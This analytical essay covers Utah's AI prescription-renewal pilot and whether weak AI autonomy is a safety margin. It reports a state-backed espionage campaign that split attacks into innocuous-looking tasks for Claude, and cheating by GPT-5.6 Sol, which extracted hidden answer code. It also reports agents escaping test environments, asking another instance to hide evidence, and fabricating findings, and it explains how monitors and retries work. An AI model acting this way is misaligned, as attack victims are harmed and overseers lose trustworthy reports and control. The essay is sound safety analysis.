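| Escalate to a doctor | 28% | 69% appropriate, 31% too cautious |

A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had hesitated over. Counting renewals that either doctor approved as appropriate raises the share from 91% to 97%. Because the second doctor saw only those cases, the second review could raise the share but not lower it. In about 3% of the recommended renewals, both doctors wanted more information.

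Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the renewals, and the state has since begun an independent evaluation. The doctors also judged each renewal on information the AI system had gathered, so their review is a weaker check than it seems. Suppose a patient taking the antidepressant sertraline has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder at another clinic and doesn't mention it. The diagnosis bears on whether she should keep taking the drug, but it isn't in the pharmacy record. The AI system recommends renewal, the doctor reads the same answers and agrees, and the case is counted as a success, so the agreement rate doesn't reveal errors that the AI system and the doctor share.

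### What clean cases can show

Even if doctors recognised every error in front of them, a small review could not rule out rare ones, just as 1,000 clean runs leave a failure rate of 3 in 1,000 possible. To see where that figure comes from, let p be the true rate of serious errors. The chance that n independent cases contain none is (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate still compatible with a clean record, at the 95% confidence level, is the p for which this chance equals 5%:

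(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 250 clean cases, the error rate could still be 1.2%. The table applies the rule to an invented but plausible volume of 50,000 renewals a year.

| Clean cases reviewed | Error rate not yet excluded | Serious errors that could still occur each year |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (stage 1) | 1.2% | 600 |
| 1,250 (stages 1 and 2) | 0.24% | 120 |
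| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

These are upper limits, and the actual numbers may be far lower. But the review in the first stage is weaker than the first row suggests. Only recommended renewals can show that the system approves drugs it should refuse. If the system recommends renewal 72% of the time, 250 decisions would include about 180 such cases, which puts the limit at 1.7%. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use is "off the charts". Repeat use adds renewals but few independent cases, because an illness that a patient fails to mention affects all of that patient's prescriptions.

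The 250 patients are also spread across 192 drugs, an average of little more than one per drug. Because common drugs will account for more of the cases, some others will probably have no reviewed case.

In the third stage, doctors would check 5–10% of renewals. At 50,000 renewals a year, that is 2,500 to 5,000 cases, so reaching 30,000 clean ones would take six to 12 years. If five dangerous renewals went out each year, a 10% sample would have a 59% chance of missing all of them. Doctors who almost always agree with the AI may also stop reading closely, as Anthropic's testers did when they approved commands.

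The count of doctor reviews should arguably start again whenever the system changes. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications in response to the decisions that doctors found too cautious. The earlier reviews would then describe a more cautious system than the one in use. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state's office said it welcomes overcaution for now and isn't rushing to reduce it. In the same article, Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an approved tool with less scrutiny than the tool faced at first.

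### The dispute with the medical board

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In April it asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement on doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who don't get one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) backed the request.

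The state refused to suspend the program a day later. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that outside medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor still approved every renewal. This was a good answer to the call for immediate suspension, since nobody was yet receiving a drug on the AI system's decision alone. It does not answer the board's objection to the third stage, in which most patients will receive their renewals that way.

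Other critics doubt that the system can gather the information a clinician would. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar, told Straight Arrow News in *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician must then work out whether the drug caused it. A contributor to Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but Doctronic cannot. The head of the American Medical Association told Fortune (2026) that physicians must remain responsible for clinical decisions.

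In its May memo, the office conceded much of this. A full medical record would show laboratory trends, new diagnoses and drugs that a hospital had stopped, which pharmacy records do not reliably contain. The office also accepted that this information matters most for chronic disease.

The office argued that ordinary renewals are often based on no more information than this. Covering doctors approve requests from a queue with little individual review, telehealth firms renew drugs for patients they have never met, and Utah pharmacists can dispense emergency refills using their own files. Requiring a medical record could also exclude the people the pilot is meant to help, since 22.1% of Utah adults lack a primary care provider. The office therefore proposed that Doctronic recommend linking the record or booking a free telehealth visit, and note the reason if a patient declines both.

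This is a fair argument against demanding perfection, but it does not show that the pilot is as safe as the usual route. According to the memo, precise national data on how closely clinicians review renewals are limited, so there is little to compare Doctronic with. The memo also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans a year die in connection with not taking medicines as prescribed. Easier renewals might prevent some of those deaths, but about three months into the pilot the office said it had no robust evidence of benefits.

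On its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges a report by outside security researchers that identified potential vulnerabilities when users deliberately attack the system. The office responds that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. The hard stops are the stronger part of this response, just as database permissions are stronger than a written freeze. The point about typical users doesn't address someone who lies to get a drug on the list.

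### Changes since the spring

In the May memo, the office proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and similar drugs from the list. For three blood thinners, it proposed asking patients about bleeding before each renewal and requiring a doctor's visit at about 90 days and current lab results on file. Patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid, would see a doctor at 60 days and then every quarter. Ticagrelor, which also prevents clots, is on the original list, but the memo does not name it among the drugs needing the extra checks.

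Utah has since dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). It also set up a joint working group with the licensing board. The pilot was still in its first stage about seven months after launch.

In October, Utah approved three more clinical pilots and arranged for third-party evaluators, as KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports. One of the companies, August AI, will renew existing prescriptions for stable adults, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Another, Nolla Health, writes new prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. Doctors check its first 100 patients in advance, the next 400 afterwards, and then at least 10% a month. Even if doctors find no errors in the first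 100 patients, the true error rate could still be 3%, which is easier to accept for a cream that may cause redness than for a blood thinner. The state's first pilot excluded new prescriptions, which the state allowed nine months later. Nolla met with the licensing board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

Doctronic's founders have talked to officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri. Several states, including Texas, Arizona and Delaware, already have similar schemes for waiving rules, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Utah could waive only its own laws, and federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). However, the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

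### Who bears the remaining errors

The short drug list rules out some failures. As long as the limits hold, the system cannot supply opioids, start a patient on the wrong drug or raise a dose. Like Waymo's exclusion of freeways, the list works even if nobody understands why the system might fail. Patients who need an excluded drug still have to find a doctor.

People have to catch the other failures. In the first stage, Doctronic's doctors do this. Later, pharmacists become the last professionals to see most renewals, though Doctronic's proposal describes them as overburdened. Patients have to know and report whatever the pharmacy record lacks. The agreement also exempts the AI system from a telehealth rule on keeping medical records and making them available to patients, which could leave a patient's next doctor with less information.

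Liability for an undetected error is harder to assign. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue and makes Doctronic cover the state's losses. But the state promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that rely on the AI system, if the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. Doctronic's public terms denied liability for malpractice and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office called for removing the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the cap, and State of Utah slides list updated terms among the improvements. Doctronic has insurance that covers the AI system, but courts have not yet decided whether the company carries a doctor's responsibility, Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026).

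A harmful renewal can go unnoticed when nobody connects the harm with it. Doctronic must report adverse outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient whose kidneys decline over a year may never tell the company, and the next doctor may blame the decline on the disease. Once routine review ends, at least 90% of renewals will go out without a doctor reading them. The state could look for these harms by comparing hospital admissions among Doctronic's patients with admissions among similar patients whose doctors renewed the same drugs.

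It could also test dangerous cases directly instead of waiting for them to turn up. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and clinicians write 300 realistic examples. If the system refuses or escalates all 300, it probably misses fewer than 1% of such cases, which implies fewer than one dangerous renewal in 100,000 requests. Ordinary review would need about 300,000 cases with no dangerous renewals to support the same claim. The result would depend on the quality of the examples and of the estimate of how common dangerous requests are, but clinicians could write the examples in weeks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* already asks applicants for a version of the product that officials can try to break, which could be used for this test.

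## A cyber-espionage campaign and weak autonomy as a safety margin

Firms narrow tasks and add checkpoints to get useful work from agents they cannot trust to work alone. People with harmful aims can do the same. This weakens the argument that a model with dangerous skills does less harm as long as it cannot carry out long tasks without help.

### The argument in its strongest form

Suppose an attack on a company's network takes 30 steps, and a model has the skills for all of them. If the model has a 95% chance of getting each step right and cannot recover from mistakes, it will complete the attack about 21% of the time. An attacker who wants better results has to add a person to notice and correct the model's mistakes.

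The need for that person limits the harm. Few people can tell a real break-in from a false lead, and most of them have legal jobs. One person can follow only a few operations at once, so the attack cannot spread to thousands of companies overnight. People also change their minds, talk to others and leave traces that investigators can follow.

The argument is even stronger when the danger comes from the model itself, such as when it tries to escape its developer's control. Nobody would be deliberately correcting its mistakes, and a single error could expose it in time for the developer to shut it down.

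### Risk judgements that rely on it

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and development. METR tested the model's capabilities but not its alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developers intended). It considers limited capability more important than alignment in preventing catastrophic loss of control of current models. METR expects alignment to matter more as models improve, so it does not treat this safety margin as permanent.

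The main measure of this margin is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures task length by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was hard to measure because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

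| How METR counted the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The first estimate is less than two working days and the last is nearly seven working weeks. METR did not consider any of them robust, and based its conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. METR was already having trouble measuring the best models with its tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR could measure.

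Developers make similar judgements about their own models. In July 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 as "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. Such tests measure whether a model can replace people, but an attacker or a research team may only need it to do most of the work.

### A campaign with people at a few decision points

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

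The operators had built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks, gave them to separate instances of Claude, and kept track of the overall attack. Each task looked legitimate on its own, so Claude, like the model in MAKER, could not see the larger purpose. The operators also claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences.

According to Anthropic, AI did 80–90% of the tactical work and people supplied 10–20% of the total effort. People chose the targets and decided whether to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, whether to use stolen credentials to get further in, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for 1–4 hours and a person for 2–10 minutes. In another, Claude worked for 2–6 hours and a person for 5–20 minutes. People supplied about 3–5% of the working time in these examples, which is less than the overall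 10–20%, perhaps because the overall estimate also includes setting up each campaign.

If people's time were the only constraint, cutting their share of the work to 10–20% would let the same team run five to ten times as many operations.

Claude's errors reduced that gain. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This supports part of the safety argument, because the checking took skilled labour. But the errors did not stop the campaign, which never depended on full autonomy.

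### Doubts about the figures

Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that many security specialists distrusted the 80–90% figure. Specialists quoted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* thought Anthropic had probably inflated the AI's role and played down the role of people. They added that the security industry already knew AI speeds up attacks.

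Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked for logs that would verify the campaign (PC Gamer, *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*). The security expert Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let other organisations look for the same intruders (Digitpatrox, *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*). But some respected experts took the report as a reason to invest in defence immediately (Murray, 2025, *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*).

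Anthropic's method is another reason for caution. The company can see only how people use Claude, and it estimated the AI's share of the work partly from the pace and volume of requests. The estimate would leave out anything the operators did with other tools or by talking to each other, so their real share may have been larger.

Even if people did 40% of the work instead of 10–20%, the same team could still run two and a half times as many operations as it could without AI. The low number of break-ins also doesn't show that the campaign failed. No firm would keep an agent that failed at most of its jobs, but a spy agency may be satisfied with access to a few of 30 organisations.

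### Why retries can replace reliability

An airline whose agent handles refunds needs a high pass^k, because every attempt has to succeed. For some kinds of misuse a high pass@k is enough, because one success will do. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, pass@k is

1 − (1 − q)^k

For an agent that succeeds 30% of the time, the two measures quickly move apart:

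| Attempts | At least one succeeds | All succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 3% |
| 5 | 83% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 97% | 0.0006% |

Retries work this well only if success is easy to recognise and failed attempts do little harm. A refund agent meets neither condition, because recognising a wrong refund requires knowing the fare rules, and the customer or the airline has already lost money by the time anyone notices. In a break-in, the attacker can often tell from the target's response whether access works, although GTG-1002 found that the model's own report is not a good enough check. A failed attempt may use only some computing time. Judging whether stolen files are valuable is harder, which may be why the group left the final choice of data to people.

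Retrying also works with less reliable models than MAKER's voting, which needs a model that is usually right. Retries can work even if the model is wrong 70% of the time, provided someone can recognise a successful attempt.

For the same reason, a 50% time horizon understates what a persistent user can get from a model. If a model makes mistakes at a constant rate throughout a task and has a horizon of 11.3 hours, METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, it would finish about 29% of 20-hour tasks. Ten independent attempts at one such task would succeed at least once about 97% of the time.

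The calculation fails if the attempts are correlated. An agent that succeeds against 30% of networks might always get into three out of ten and never into the other seven, so repeated attempts on the same network wouldn't help. An attacker who doesn't mind which organisation is breached can try more organisations instead. If one network in ten is vulnerable, the chance that at least one of 30 is vulnerable is about 96%.

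### Ten attempts at a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take people 20 hours to complete. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulation, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

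AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which succeeded in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulated network, which the earlier version had never completed, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first network in three of ten attempts (AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*).

If all 32 steps had to succeed and were equally hard, a 30% overall success rate would require about 96.3% success per step, and 60% would require about 98.4%. Raising per-step success by about two percentage points would therefore double the number of completed attacks.

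With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six could be partly chance. But even at 7%, an attacker with ten tries would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and performance was still rising at that limit. In its separate tests of shorter tasks, it notes that using a low token limit and a simple harness understates what models can do. The safety margin therefore depends on the whole system, because someone with a larger budget or a better harness may get further with the same model.

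The simulation omits much of what makes real attacks difficult. The model starts with access to the network. The networks are small and have no defenders or defensive tools, and actions that would set off an alarm carry no penalty. AISI says it therefore cannot tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system, and plans to add active defences to its tests.

### When failure is expensive

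The simulation thus models an attacker who faces no consequences for failed attempts. Most replies to the retry argument are about the consequences of failure.

Suppose that each failed attempt has a probability d of exposing the attacker and ending the campaign. An attempt can then end in three ways. It succeeds with probability q, it fails and ends the campaign with probability (1 − q)d, or it fails unnoticed and the attacker tries again. Only the first two end the campaign, so the chance that it ends in success is

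q / (q + (1 − q)d)

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Agent that succeeds 30% of the time | Agent that succeeds 3% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 98% | 76% |
| 10% | 81% | 24% |
| 50% | 46% | 6% |
| 100% | 30% | 3% |

An agent that is ten times less reliable takes longer but eventually succeeds if nobody notices its failures. If defenders notice half of them, it almost never succeeds. Weak autonomy therefore gives much more protection where someone is watching. A limit built into the target's systems, such as an account without permission to read certain files, works even if nobody notices the agent's failures.

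Detection ended GTG-1002's use of Claude, but by then the group had broken into several organisations. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and the company banned accounts over the following ten days as it worked out the extent of the campaign. Attackers who ran an openly available model on their own computers would avoid this kind of detection, because no provider would see their requests and only the targets could notice the model's failures.

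Using an unreliable agent also takes skilled labour. Suppose that a skilled person needs half an hour to set up and check each attempt, and would need 20 hours to do the job alone. If the agent succeeds 30% of the time, each success takes about 1.7 hours of that person's time. At a 1% success rate it takes 50 hours, which is longer than doing the job alone. The agent saves time only if it succeeds more than 2.5% of the time. On these invented figures, weak autonomy stops being much of an obstacle long before an agent becomes dependable.

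Anthropic warns that less experienced groups with fewer resources can now potentially carry out large-scale attacks. The GTG-1002 case is weak evidence for this because it shows what AI adds to a skilled team. Anthropic describes the group as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, and it had the staff to build the software and check Claude's claims.

Some harmful tasks allow only one try, as in the last row of the table. A gang that would be happy with any of 30 companies has 30 chances, but a spy who wants the files of one particular ministry may get only one before the ministry closes the security gap, so reliability matters as much to the spy as it does to an airline.

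### AI research with people at checkpoints

None of these problems is much of an obstacle in AI research. Most experiments fail anyway, and repeating one takes computing time. Many results come with a score, so success is often easy to recognise. The people at the checkpoints are already employees and have no reason to hide. If weak autonomy is a safety margin in this field, it has to work by slowing research down.

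Anthropic rates AI's role in its own research on a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and no area Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

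At OpenAI, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, 2026). Even so, the company's agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday its researchers put in. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly treats this ratio as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace, since an agent can run all day without producing anything useful.

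An agent that needs frequent intervention can still save a lot of time. Suppose a task would take a researcher six hours, and instructing, correcting and checking an agent takes one hour per attempt. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time, the researcher spends about 1.7 hours per completed task instead of six.

A saving on some tasks does not speed up the whole process equally, because the remaining tasks take up a growing share of the time. Programmers know this as Amdahl's law. If tasks that make up a share a of the work go s times as fast, the whole goes faster by a factor of

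1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

If AI led 26% of the work and did it instantly, while everything else stayed the same, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The overall speedup depends more on how much AI speeds up the roughly 64% of the work that it shares with people. If the AI-led work takes a tenth of its old time and the remaining 10% of the work does not change, research goes 1.8 times as fast when the shared work goes 1.5 times as fast, and 2.2 times as fast when the shared work goes twice as fast. These estimates treat shares of work as shares of time, which Anthropic's index may not measure, and they leave out any waiting for computers.

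Neither company's figures show a sustained doubling of the pace of research. Anthropic judged in July that Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of agent use, because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck. That has already happened at Anthropic, where people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. For code, then, the need for people slows the work, as the safety argument predicts.

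But companies have strong reasons to remove such bottlenecks, and the calculation above suggests that research could double in speed while people still took part in all of it. Finding that a model cannot fully automate research would not rule out such a speedup. METR (2026) made a related criticism in its original review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It thought the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* now treats the acceleration of AI research separately from whether a developer could catch a misbehaving agent.

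### Models that act on their own

Weak autonomy protects best against a model acting against its developer's wishes, because no person sorts the model's successes from its failures and the developer can respond to the first attempt it notices. METR's judgement about GPT-5.6 Sol concerned this danger, so a spying campaign run by people does not refute it.

The protection depends on the developer noticing misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported its models' misbehaviour, which included attempts to get another instance to conceal evidence. METR would worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that agents also escaped their test environments in 2026 and hacked an outside company, so a restricted environment provides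 a safety margin only while it contains the agents.

Running many agents also gives rare behaviour more chances to occur. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, and that they made more than a billion decisions that month. Something that happens once in a million decisions would have happened about a thousand times. An automatic monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 actions. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automatic review, and about 50 cases a week reach a person.
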